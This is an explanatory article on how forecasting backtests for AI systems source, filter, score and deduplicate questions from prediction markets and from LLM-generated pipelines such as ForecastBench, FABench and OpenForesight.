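# Prediction-Market Questions and LLM-Generated Questions for Backtesting AI Forecasters

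## Forecasting backtests and their two main sources of questions

A forecasting backtest measures how well an AI system predicts events by asking about events whose outcomes are already known, so the tester can score the forecasts immediately. The tester picks a past date, say July 1, 2026, and asks the system for the probability of something that was still undecided on that day. The system may use only information that was public by then. Researchers also call the method pastcasting, hindcasting or retrodiction. The systems tested are mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them work as agents, meaning they run their own searches and read the results before answering.

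Backtest questions come mostly from two sources. People wrote some of them for prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where a crowd bet on the answer or estimated it at the time. Language models and simple programs generated most of the rest from news articles, event calendars and statistical series.

### Why testers turn to the past

The obvious way to test a forecaster is to ask it about future events and wait for the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the ideal method but notes that it can take months or years. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a live test of this kind, with a new set of 1,000 questions every two weeks. The questions look from a week to ten years ahead, and the longest-range ones will resolve too late to help anyone choose between the models of 2024. To produce scores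 sooner, *ForecastBench* grades forecasts on open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast, which is the combined probability of the people betting or forecasting on the question, and replaces it with the true outcome once that is known. This is a reasonable stopgap, but until a question resolves, the score measures agreement with the crowd rather than accuracy.

A backtest removes the wait for questions to resolve. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) dated all 287 questions in their set, FABench, to July 1, 2026, with a median deadline 62 days later. Once the outcomes were on record, they could score any model on the whole set immediately. Every model also faced the same questions, whereas systems tested live in different months answer different ones.

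The drawback of backtesting is that the answers already exist. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model asked today who won the 2022 football World Cup names Argentina from memory. A forecaster can also find outcomes through a search engine, and sometimes a question's inclusion in a backtest is enough to reveal its answer.

### The parts of a question

Most backtest questions are yes-or-no questions. Each has a forecast date, the past date from which the forecaster is supposed to predict. Whether information was available on that date depends on when it was published, not on when the events happened. Wang and colleagues asked whether the first official estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 would beat the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The question was still fair on July 1, after the quarter had ended, because the Office for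 National Statistics did not release its estimate until August 13.

Resolution means deciding how a question came out, using criteria its writer set in the question text. The criteria have to cover awkward cases. For example, one FABench question is whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots in an American football game on September 9, 2026. A tie counts as No, and a postponement past that day leaves the question unresolved. When the criteria cannot settle a question, the people running the question set or platform cancel it, which forecasters call annulment.

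### Scoring a forecast by hand

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The score of a set is the average over its questions. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is −ln p if the answer was Yes and −ln(1 − p) if it was No. Lower is better for both scores.

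One of Wang and colleagues' questions was whether the live-action remake of *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its first weekend. The models gave probabilities between 0.72 and 0.99. The film made $43.1 million, so the answer was no (y = 0). A forecast of 0.72 therefore has a Brier score of (0.72 − 0)² = 0.52 and a logarithmic score of −ln(0.28) = 1.27.

| Probability of Yes, when the outcome is No | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
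|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.72 (lowest forecast for *Moana*) | 0.52 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 (highest forecast for *Moana*) | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite |

If an event doesn't happen, having forecast it at 0.99 instead of 0.72 nearly doubles the Brier score but multiplies the logarithmic score by 3.6. A single overconfident wrong forecast can therefore greatly worsen an average logarithmic score, which may be part of why most tests of AI forecasters report Brier scores.

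The film opened below every published forecast, so a high probability for *Moana* was a fair reading of the evidence and does not show that the models forecast badly. On whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on July 16, models without search gave a hold a probability of 0.60 to 0.83. With search, they found a split vote on the bank's committee and the governor's guidance, and none gave a hold more than 0.30. The bank raised the rate. A forecast of 0.83 scores 0.69 on this question and a forecast of 0.30 scores 0.09, and in this case the gap reflects research that a forecaster could have done. Averaging over many questions is needed to separate such differences from luck.

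Both scores are strictly proper: a forecaster does best, on average, by stating exactly what it believes. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Suppose the true chance of Yes is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p = q. The forecaster can't change the second term. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability receives an average penalty of 0.21 on an event with a 70% chance, and about 0.05 on an event with a 95% chance. Scores therefore depend on the questions as well as the forecaster.

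Under the same formula, scores depend on the Yes rate, the share of a set's yes-or-no questions that resolve Yes. A forecaster who knows only the Yes rate r and gives it as the answer to every question scores r(1 − r). In FABench, 62% of questions resolved Yes, so this forecaster would score 0.24. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a Yes rate of 29%, which gives a score of 0.21. Of the 3,427 resolved Polymarket markets from which Ye and colleagues started, only 17% resolved Yes, so the same strategy would score 0.14 there, which would look impressive on FABench.

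Some results use the Brier Index, which is easier to interpret and equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A constant forecast of 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.4, equivalent to a Brier score of 0.17.

### Questions that people wrote

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the answer to a question is Yes and nothing if it is No. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* explains why the price works as a probability. A contract on an event with a 40% chance is worth 40 cents on average. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher expects to profit by buying at that price, and the buying pushes the price up. Strictly, the price reflects the beliefs of people who were willing to trade, and how close it comes to the true chance is an empirical question.

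Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. Rumage, in *What Is Kalshi?*, describes Kalshi as a federally regulated exchange on which market demand sets the prices. A new Polymarket market has no price until two people make offers that add up to $1. For example, if one offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, the first gets a Yes share and the second gets a No share. After that, Polymarket usually displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. If those are $0.34 and $0.40 for Yes, it displays 37%, although a buyer would have to pay 40 cents and a seller would get 34. When the gap is wider than ten cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead. An archived price of 37% may therefore be a midpoint at which nobody traded or, in a quiet market, the price of an old trade. Among the 33 Polymarket questions in FABench, lifetime trading ranged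 from $732 to $40.5 million, with a median of about $10,400. Prices at the low end reflect too little trading to be much of a crowd forecast.

Manifold uses a play-money currency called mana. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, new users start with 500 mana, which they cannot convert to cash. Anyone can open a market on any question, and the person who opens it decides how it resolves and may use personal judgement. *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold* gives "Will I enjoy moving to Miami" as a legitimate example. That question would be unsuitable for a backtest, so a tester who uses Manifold has to filter its questions.

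Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market, because members buy no shares and stake no money. They enter probabilities and earn scores designed to reward honest forecasts. The site combines all the forecasts, weighted by time, into a "Community Prediction". Questions can run for many years. One that opened in 2018 asks whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035.

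Karger and colleagues use the convenient term "market question" for questions from all of these sites, including Metaculus. A typical example, which FABench takes from Polymarket, is "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" Wang and colleagues kept the market's wording and resolution rule, and recorded the last price before the forecast date, from less than a minute earlier. Market questions are useful mainly because this price gives a human forecast of the same event from the same moment. They are also plentiful. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws its sample of 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets.

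### Questions that programs and language models write

The simplest automatic method needs no language model. A program inserts values from a data series into a fixed sentence, called a template. For example, one ForecastBench question is whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on a given later day than on the day the forecast is due. With eight later days, from a week to ten years ahead, this template yields eight forecasts for one station. The GDP question in FABench also comes from a template. A fixed rule sets its 0.6% threshold from figures published before the forecast date, so no person or program can choose the threshold with the outcome in mind.

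Language models can write questions about events that no data series records. In advance generation, they write them while the outcome is still open. Bosse and colleagues had LLM agents research the live web between September 27 and October 2, 2025, and write questions that would resolve by the end of that year. One asked whether the US count of measles cases for 2025 would reach 2,000. The agents produced 1,499 usable questions, and a separate group of agents resolved them in January 2026. Such a question set starts as a live test and later becomes a backtest. Bosse and colleagues used theirs both ways. Gemini 3 Pro came out too late for the October research, so they gave it the notes that GPT-5 had collected in October and told it that the date was in October.

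Retrospective generation means writing questions after the events, as if someone had asked them earlier. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, give a language model a news article and have it write questions that the article answers. One of the questions was whether a committee of the US House of Representatives would vote unanimously, by March 2024, to advance a bill that could ban TikTok, which it did. The method is fast and can produce questions about any past month with archived news. Its weakness is that the model works from the answer, so a question may depend on details that were unforeseeable. In the same set, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit, which nobody could have thought to ask beforehand.

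FABench shows that the line between writing questions in advance and writing them retrospectively is not quite sharp. Its agents wrote questions after the forecast date had passed, but they were meant to find events in calendars and news published before that date, much as an agent working in advance would. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in the first release were written with the outcomes visible. For judging a question set, what the writer could see therefore matters more than when they wrote the questions.

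### History

For *ForecastQA* (2020), Jin, Khanna and colleagues paid crowdworkers to read news articles from 2019 and write questions whose answers people would have had to forecast before the articles were published. Each of the 10,392 questions had a cutoff date, and models could read only earlier articles. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), Zou, Xiao and colleagues thought many of these questions were nonsensical (one asked how many people "the Representative of an internet" would speak to). For their own dataset, Autocast, they turned to experienced forecasters, taking 6,707 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, along with the crowd's forecasts over time. The best model answered 65% of Autocast's yes-or-no questions correctly, and the human crowd 92%.

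By 2024 language models wrote well enough to replace crowdworkers in writing questions, and news-based sets returned on a larger scale. Daily Oracle, by Dai and colleagues, held 31,510 questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. In the 2026 sets by Bosse and colleagues (January) and Wang and colleagues (October), agents look for events that are still pending instead of working backwards from a report of what happened.

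### What separates the two sources

Four factors matter when choosing between market questions and generated ones, or when judging a result based on either. The first is coverage. A market set can include only events that a platform chose to list, while a generated set can cover any event in the news and calendars it draws on. The second is how reliably outcomes are determined. Depending on the source, a question may be resolved by a single Manifold user's judgement, a statistics office's release, or an LLM agent's interpretation, and these methods fail at different rates and in different ways.

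Selection is harder to see from outside. A person or program chose which questions to keep, often already knowing the answers. The last issue is whether scores from different question sets are comparable, since comparing them directly can be very misleading. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, has a Brier score of 0.134 on the questions of Bosse and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has about 0.17 on FABench. The older model has the better score, but the questions, the Yes rates and the research behind the forecasts all differ, so these two scores alone can't show which model forecasts better.

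## Drawing a question set from prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Testers who take their questions from platforms usually do so because someone cared enough about each event to ask about it, the question was written before anyone knew the outcome, and it comes with a human forecast from the time. But a raw archive also holds private bets, jokes, near-duplicates and markets that hardly anyone traded. Removing them is most of the work of preparing the question set, and each removal changes what the test measures.

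### Choosing the platforms

The four main platforms differ greatly in size, although their figures count different things. Kalshi's count money traded. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) reports that platforms like Polymarket and Kalshi trade billions of dollars a month and that sports betting makes up about 90% of Kalshi's volume.

| Platform | Size | Period | Source |
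|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | more than 600,000 resolved yes-or-no markets | 2021–2026 | *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* |
| Kalshi | billions of dollars a month, about 90% of it on sport | 2026 | Asterisk |
| Manifold | 1,000 to 6,000 resolved questions a month | second half of 2024 | Paleka and colleagues |
| Metaculus | 800 open questions in ForecastBench's question bank | 2024 | Karger and colleagues |

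Polymarket is the obvious choice for a tester who needs many recent questions with real-money prices. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* puts sport at 37% of Polymarket's monthly volume and 81% of Kalshi's. These are shares of money traded rather than of questions, but a tester who picks Kalshi's highest-volume markets will probably end up with a test about sport. Manifold covers almost anything, but its questions need heavy filtering.

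Metaculus is smaller and more careful. The Metaculus Cup, its seasonal contest between top humans and AIs, has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, calls Metaculus professionally curated but estimates that the platform annuls roughly 8% of its questions.

The number of open questions on a platform is a poor guide to how many can be used in a backtest. In 2024, ForecastBench's bank of open questions held more from Metaculus (800) than from Polymarket (534) or Manifold (392). *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) later collected ForecastBench's platform questions that had resolved and that news could plausibly have decided. Its sample of 500 contained 334 from Polymarket, 89 from Manifold and 57 from Metaculus. Metaculus questions can stay open for years, which probably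 explains much of the difference.

### Exporting the resolved questions

For each question, the tester needs the exact wording, the resolution criteria, the opening date, the scheduled closing date, the outcome and the price history. The scheduled closing date is needed because a market may close as soon as the event happens, so the actual closing date can reveal the outcome. If a question asks whether a minister will resign by December, for example, a closing date in June reveals the resignation. collingray's dataset *forecasting*, a public collection of Metaculus and Manifold questions from March 2024 to March 2025, always gives the scheduled date, even where the market closed early, so a tester can show a model both the opening and closing dates.

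Price histories are easy to omit from a question set, but without them it is hard to compare models with human forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* takes questions, outcomes, dates and categories from Polymarket's records, but no prices. It can therefore compare its models only with a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes, and it names the lack of a human baseline as a limitation.

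The question also has to fit the forecast date. For the July release of FABench, Wang and colleagues accepted a Polymarket question only if it opened before July 1, closed after that date, resolved Yes or No by September 16 and had prices from around July 1. Any backtest has to require a resolution, which excludes annulled questions because they have no outcome to score. However, keeping only resolved questions can itself reveal answers.

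### Removing personal and vague questions

Filtering starts with personal questions, which are common on Manifold. Paleka and colleagues found "Will I lift weights today?" among those that resolved in 2024. A forecaster has nothing to research for such a question, and only the person who asked it can check the answer.

An archive of thousands of questions is too long to screen by hand, so testers usually use a language model. Karger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort questions by topic and reject those of low quality. Other testers replace the single prompt with several separate checks, which cost more but can establish whether a question is personal, whether its criteria name a source, and whether they cover a postponement. Either way, the model should be given the question and its criteria but not the outcome. A model shown the outcome might call a question vague merely because the result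 was surprising.

This step is still necessary for questions from real-money markets. Paleka and colleagues note repeated mistaken or controversial resolutions on Polymarket, although *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* argues that financial settlement filters out ambiguous questions.

### Setting a volume or participant threshold

The next filter drops questions that few people traded or forecast. Karger and colleagues prefer actively traded questions because they tend to be better written. A busy market also gives a more meaningful crowd forecast, which matters if the tester wants to compare the AI with people.

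Requiring a minimum level of activity leaves a much smaller question set. Paleka and colleagues found that in each month of the second half of 2024, more than half of the questions Manifold resolved had fewer than 12 forecasters. A minimum of 12 would therefore have left fewer than 500 questions in a month with 1,000 resolutions. collingray applied a stricter filter, removing Manifold markets below the 75th percentile for volume or number of traders. Either cutoff alone discards three quarters of the markets.

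Many of the discarded questions are sound but attracted few forecasters. Short-lived questions are the most likely to be discarded, since a question that is open for two days has little time to attract forecasters. The threshold therefore skews the set towards longer horizons, which the tester may not have intended. A minimum number of forecasters per day open would treat short and long questions more evenly.

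The right minimum number of forecasters also varies within a platform. In October 2026, the *Animal Futures tournament update* (2026) reported 48 to 71 forecasters on each of the 16 original questions in one Metaculus tournament, but only 8 to 17 on each of ten questions in another tournament on global health. A minimum of 12 would keep every question in the animal tournament but could remove some of the health questions, regardless of their quality.

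A threshold on lifetime trading volume favors questions with eventful outcomes. Lifetime volume includes trades made after the forecast date, and a market may attract most of its money because something dramatic happened after that date. Counting only earlier trades avoids this bias.

A tester can also keep the low-volume markets and report them separately. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* splits its markets into thirds by volume and compares the scores across the thirds. This keeps the short-lived questions in the set and still lets readers see whether the results depend on obscure ones.

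### Keeping one question per event

Platforms often split an event into several possible outcomes. Astral Codex Ten mentions a $686,000 Polymarket market on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week, with ranges such as 140 to 164. If an export turns ten such ranges into ten yes-or-no questions, only one can resolve Yes, so the Yes rate is 10% because of how the platform divided the event. All ten questions also depend on the same event, so a forecaster who misjudges the number of tweets is likely to do badly on several at once.

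The tester can fix this by keeping one question per event, as long as they choose it without regard to the outcome. If they always kept the winning range, every answer would be Yes. They could instead keep the range with the most trading before the forecast date, or draw one at random. Keeping all the ranges does let the tester check whether a forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, but that measures consistency rather than accuracy.

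Series of similar questions need a separate limit. Daily questions on whether Bitcoin will close above a certain price concern different days, so a rule of one question per event would keep them all. A limit of one question per template stops such a series from filling the set.

### Fixing the forecast date

A tester can give every question the same forecast date or give each its own. A common date is simpler, because one archive of earlier news serves the whole set and every forecaster starts from the same state of the world. But many outcomes may then depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election. An unskilled forecaster who treated one result as certain could have done very well or very badly on dozens of questions about 2025. They recommend several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date.

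Setting a separate forecast date for each question gives the tester more control over the horizon. The tester can, for example, place every forecast 30 days before the question's deadline. Each question then needs its own information cutoff. The forecast dates must be based on the scheduled deadline, because a date halfway between the opening and the actual resolution depends on when the event happened and can reveal something about the answer.

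### Recording the crowd forecast

The crowd forecast should be the last one before the forecast date, as in FABench, because an older price makes the crowd look worse than it was. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared two prices for 3,175 resolved market questions from ForecastBench. Prices from the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767. Prices from ten days earlier, when ForecastBench built the question set, scored 0.0843, about 10% worse. An AI with fresh news could beat the older price just by knowing what happened in those ten days. A price from after the forecast date would give the crowd the same unfair advantage over the AI.

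Crowd forecasts are generally accurate enough to be worth recording. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An average over a million questions is weak evidence about the accuracy of the price in one thinly traded market, so the tester should store the trading volume with the price.

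The recorded price can also be used to filter questions. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Even a mediocre forecaster scores well on such questions, so a set full of them needs more questions to distinguish good forecasters from mediocre ones. Dropping them involves no hindsight, because the price predates the outcome. But it also removes the occasional upset, so the set can't show whether a forecaster is overconfident about events that look settled.

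### FABench's two Polymarket samples

Wang and colleagues sampled Polymarket twice in 2026, using quite different methods. For one sample, with a forecast date of March 1, they selected 300 yes-or-no questions on eleven topics from 31,550 markets that closed after that day, taking at most one question per event and per template. If a market opened later in March, they used its opening date as the forecast date. The deadlines ranged from a few hours to 671 days ahead, with a median of 92 days.

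The set is large enough for a useful average, and the limits on events and templates keep a single story from dominating it. But some of its features reflect its origin in an archive. Only 22% of the questions resolved Yes. A deadline 671 days after March 1 falls around the end of 2027, so a question with that deadline must have resolved early if it had already resolved in 2026, which is a clue to the answer.

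For the July release, the program searched Polymarket for topics trending on July 1, kept the eligible markets, and ranked those within each event by trading volume. Experts then chose the final 33 markets from the top candidates. There was no minimum volume, so the median market had only about $10,400 in lifetime trading.

Expert selection has some merit, since human judgment can be a better guide to a question's importance than trading volume. But these markets had already resolved, so the experts might have known some of the outcomes when they chose the questions. The July sample is also small, with 12 questions on finance and none on geopolitics or weather. The March procedure with a minimum volume before the forecast date would be a better one to copy for comparing AI with a crowd.

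### How ForecastBench combines market and template questions

ForecastBench is the best-known test to mix the two kinds of question. It is a live test, but a tester could build a question set the same way for past dates. The original rounds had 1,000 questions. Half of these were pairs of events, and the forecaster had to give a probability for each combination, such as both happening or only one. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that rounds in October 2025 had 500 questions, 250 from platforms and 250 from templates. Dominus reports the same division in August 2026.

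The market half comes from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a smaller platform. Karger and colleagues use a program that adds actively traded questions to a bank every night, removes those that have resolved and assigns topics to the rest. Every two weeks, it aims to draw the same number of questions from each platform so that the largest doesn't dominate. It also aims to spread each platform's questions evenly over topics. An equal split between platforms isn't always possible, because 250 questions would require about 62 from each and in 2024 the bank held only 15 from RAND.

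The questions vary a good deal. In September 2025, they included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

The half of the questions built from templates comes from five data sources. The table shows how many questions each source contributed to the 2024 bank (from Karger and colleagues) and the main templates (from Paleka and colleagues).

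| Data source | What the templates ask | Questions in bank |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests | Will a country have more events of some type, such as riots, than its recent average? | 3,150 |
| Yahoo! Finance | Will a share close higher than on the day forecasts are due? | 504 |
| Wikipedia | Will a swimmer still hold a record, a chess player's rating rise, or a vaccine exist? | 335 |
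| FRED, a database of economic statistics | Will an interest rate or other series have increased? | 166 |
| DBnomics | Will it be warmer at a French weather station? | 52 |

The ACLED question templates base each threshold on a country's past average. One asks whether a country will have more riots in the 30 days before the resolution date than its 30-day average over the 360 days before forecasts are due. If that average is 3, four riots are enough for Yes. Another adds one to the average, multiplies the sum by ten, and asks whether the number of riots will exceed the result, which is 40 in this example. Adding one keeps the threshold above zero for a country that had no riots in those 360 days.

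ACLED supplies three quarters of the template questions in the bank. Drawing equally from the five sources reduces its share to about a fifth of each round. Without that rule, the template half would mostly test forecasts of political violence.

ForecastBench takes one forecast for each market question but up to eight for each template question, one per resolution date. The 250 template questions can therefore produce 2,000 forecasts, while the market half produces 250. To keep the template questions from outweighing the market questions, ForecastBench scores the halves separately and averages the two results. Dominus notes that by August 2026, 57 resolved market questions counted as much as 521 template questions in the score of the superforecasters, a group of people with strong forecasting records. Each market question thus had about nine times the weight of a template question.

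The mix makes sense because templates supply outcomes on a predictable schedule, while platforms supply one-off events and a crowd forecast. The two kinds of question overlap somewhat. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, calls some of the market questions "dataset questions in market clothing", citing casualty counts in ongoing wars and commodity prices on a given day. The template half may change, since the operators announced updated questions for autumn 2026.

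Old ForecastBench rounds are convenient for backtests because the questions are already filtered and each market question has a stored price. Lu and Zhang pooled the rounds from July 2024 to August 2025, found 734 distinct platform questions that met their conditions, and sampled 500 of them. Only 15% of the sample resolved Yes. Such an archive has few long-running questions with known outcomes. Of the 90 market questions that ForecastBench gave its human forecasters in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026.

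## Generating a question set with language models

Traders haven't debated the wording of a generated question or priced it, so the tester needs another way to find bad questions. Most pipelines generate far more questions than they need and discard the bad ones.

### Drafting questions while the outcomes are open

Bosse and colleagues' pipeline is a well-documented example of advance generation. They began with 2,500 short texts, called seeds. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, the seeds were news articles from the databases GDELT and Media Cloud, and the written reasoning behind revenue forecasts for S&P 500 companies. For each seed, an agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, which produced 14,073 drafts in total.

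The agents could treat a seed as loose inspiration. Each question had to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025, from a source that would have the answer by December 31. A good forecast had to fall between 5% and 95%. The instructions also ruled out questions on which a forecaster could do little better than copy an existing number, such as the probability implied by an option price. This excludes most questions about share prices, which are common in template sets.

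Every agent in this pipeline could search the web, which was necessary because a model's training data ends months before it writes a question. Without search, it can't tell which events that were pending in its training data have since happened. For example, one question in the set concerns the second review of Pakistan's loan program at the International Monetary Fund. A model whose training data ended in April 2025 would probably have written a question about the first review instead. That question would have looked sound, even though the fund had completed the first review in May, months before the question was written.

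Models invent sources for a similar reason. Resolution criteria need a source, often with a link, and a model can easily write a report title or web address that follows an agency's usual pattern, whether or not the page exists. An agent with search reduces the problem because it can open the page and check what it contains. Even so, an expert who checked 100 of the finished questions found two that relied on sources that never published the necessary data.

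### One question from draft to final wording

For the question about US measles cases in 2025, an agent reading about the outbreak might first propose something like "Will measles keep spreading in the US?" Nobody could score that question, because "keep spreading" has no agreed test.

A second agent turned each draft into a full question with a title, a background section and resolution criteria. It had to define every important term, give a time zone with every date and name a source that would certainly exist when the question resolved. If an event was too vague to define, the agent could replace it with something countable. One example in the instructions is replacing a war between China and Taiwan with more than ten missiles fired by either side within 24 hours.

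The finished measles title specifies "CDC-reported U.S. measles cases", a total of "at least 2,000" and a deadline of December 31 in Coordinated Universal Time. Because it names the CDC, the US public health agency, the agency's published count determines the answer, and undiagnosed cases don't affect it. "At least" means that a count of exactly 2,000 resolves the question to yes. The resolution criteria still need to specify whether a case from late December counts if the CDC reports it in January.

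The second agent could also change the number. Its instructions were to choose the threshold with the most uncertainty, ideally one with a probability between 30% and 70%, and to state the latest figure in a background section. An agent following these instructions would look up the current measles count and choose a total that the outbreak might or might not reach by the end of December.

Further agents then checked each question, each looking for a different kind of fault.

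| Check | What the agent did | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Judged whether more research would change a forecast and whether two good forecasters could disagree | Bad, meh, good or great |
| Ambiguity | Went through the terms, dates and thresholds, and estimated whether ten readers of the source would agree | Bad, meh, good or great |
| Resolvability | Opened the source, looked up the current value and judged whether an agent could settle the question later | Four grades from "very certainly no" to "very certainly yes" |
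| Difficulty | Made a trial forecast | A probability |

Separate checks are useful because a question can have one fault without the others. For example, whether a coin will land heads is a clear question, but research can't improve the forecast. For the measles question, the resolvability check is the most concrete. The agent has to find the CDC's page and read the current count, and if it can't, an agent in January probably won't be able to either.

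If the tester drops questions that one model's trial forecast puts near 0% or 100%, the remaining set leans towards events that are uncertain by that model's estimates. Filtering with a different model might have left a different set. The filter doesn't use the outcomes, so it introduces no hindsight.

### Removing duplicates

Many seeds covered the same news, so the drafts overlapped. The pipeline converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped questions whose embeddings were close together. A language model compared pairs of questions to identify duplicates. After all the checks, 1,499 questions were left, or 11% of the drafts.

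Bosse and colleagues drew 15 random pairs of questions from each of twelve topic groups and had GPT-5.2 rate their similarity. It found no duplicates among the 180 pairs and rated 70% of them completely different. This is weaker evidence against duplication than it seems, because two random questions from a group of a hundred or more will rarely be duplicates even if the group contains many. If one question in ten had an exact duplicate in its group, a sample like this would miss all of them almost 80% of the time.

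Some near-duplicates survived. One published question was whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would lift off on a second orbital mission by the end of 2025, and another was whether it would launch NASA's ESCAPADE spacecraft in the same period. ESCAPADE was the payload of that second mission, so the two questions had practically the same answer. Their wording differs enough to pass a text-similarity check, and an agent would have to look up the launch schedule to notice the overlap. A better test would compare each question with its nearest neighbors instead of random partners and have a model judge whether one event could decide both.

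### Questions that go stale before anyone forecasts them

The agents wrote their questions around the end of September, but the models' research for their forecasts began on October 21. Some questions were settled in between. One was whether at least ten hostages held in Gaza would be released alive under a negotiated agreement between October 15 and December 31. Hamas freed the last 20 living hostages on October 13, so the answer was certain to be No before the period began.

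Another question was whether the US government would have a shutdown of at least five consecutive days in the same period. A shutdown had begun on October 1 and was still going on, so the answer was settled as Yes by October 20. A model with search could get both questions right just by reading the news. These two examples don't show how common the problem is, but it is easy to fix. The tester can repeat the check for already settled questions on the day of the forecasts, or collect the forecasts as soon as the questions are ready.

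The set also has a more general bias toward questions that resolve No. News articles often report that a large institution plans to do something, and an agent turns this into a question about whether it will happen within three months. Bosse and colleagues found that such questions almost always resolved No, because governments and bodies like the European Union work slowly. The agents aimed for questions with probabilities near the middle of the range, but only 29% of all the questions resolved Yes. A forecaster who learned to distrust announced timetables would do well on this set without knowing much about any particular institution.

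### What outside forecasters thought of the questions

Bosse and colleagues paid expert forecasters from outside the team to rate 149 of the questions. The experts accepted 75.2%. They gave 16.8% a "soft reject", meaning the question could be resolved but was trivial or uninteresting, and 8.1% a "hard reject" for ambiguity or some other flaw that would probably prevent resolution.

The paper gives the counts as 122, 25 and 12, which add up to 159 instead of 149. An accepted count of 112 fits both the total and the percentage, so 122 is almost certainly a misprint.

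With only 12 hard rejections, the true share of flawed questions could be between about 5% and 14%. At the observed rates, the full set would contain about 120 flawed questions and 250 trivial ones. That is respectable for an automatic process, and the trivial questions do limited damage because every forecaster gets them right, so they mostly shrink the differences in score. But the experts did not also rate human-written questions, so it is unclear whether a 25% rejection rate is better or worse than a platform's.

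The experts were also judging the questions before the outcomes were known. An expert later resolved a sample of 100 questions by hand and had to annul only three. The difference may be due to chance, because both samples are small, or the raters may have been stricter than necessary.

FutureSearch, the company behind the pipeline, sells forecasting services, so it has a commercial interest in tests where AI agents that do a lot of research score well, and in its claim that such a benchmark can never become too easy. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported the work. The paper includes all the prompts, so a tester who doubts the results can repeat the steps with other models and raters.

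### Writing questions from published articles

Generating questions about past events removes the wait for outcomes. *Curating the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2026) describes OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions for training forecasting models, first released in December 2025. The questions come from Common Crawl News, a public archive that stores copies of news pages with the date of capture. A live page may be updated long after the date printed on it, but a stored copy can't change.

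As with Daily Oracle, a language model writes each question from an article that answers it. It adds a background section and criteria phrased as if the event had not happened yet. Wang and colleagues note that more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing. Another step therefore rewrites or rejects questions that give the answer away, and a simple text search removes any that still contain it. The full process removed about 90% of the original questions.

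To check the stored answers, Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B each question with its source article, and it answered 95% correctly. This confirms that the questions match their articles, but not that anyone could have forecast the outcomes, because a question about an unforeseeable detail would pass the check just as easily.

In one experiment, training a small model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to look for hints in the wording. Training on 30,000 questions with the hints edited out improved the forecasts, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved them more. Such hints would also make a question set a poor test, because a model could score better by using them.

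A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, generated the test questions. In a trial on 500 *Guardian* articles, it cost about ten times as much as the model that generated the training questions, but it followed the instructions better and produced 207 usable questions. For the test, it generated 1,000 questions, 200 from each of five news outlets. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that another model couldn't answer even with a search engine, then those whose answers had been public too early, and finally filtered the rest by hand, which left 302 questions.

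### How FutureSim reduced 10,000 articles to 330 questions

*FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method for a simulation in which agents move through the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. New articles arrive each simulated day, and the agents can revise each forecast until its question resolves. The questions were generated from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles, and only 330 were kept.

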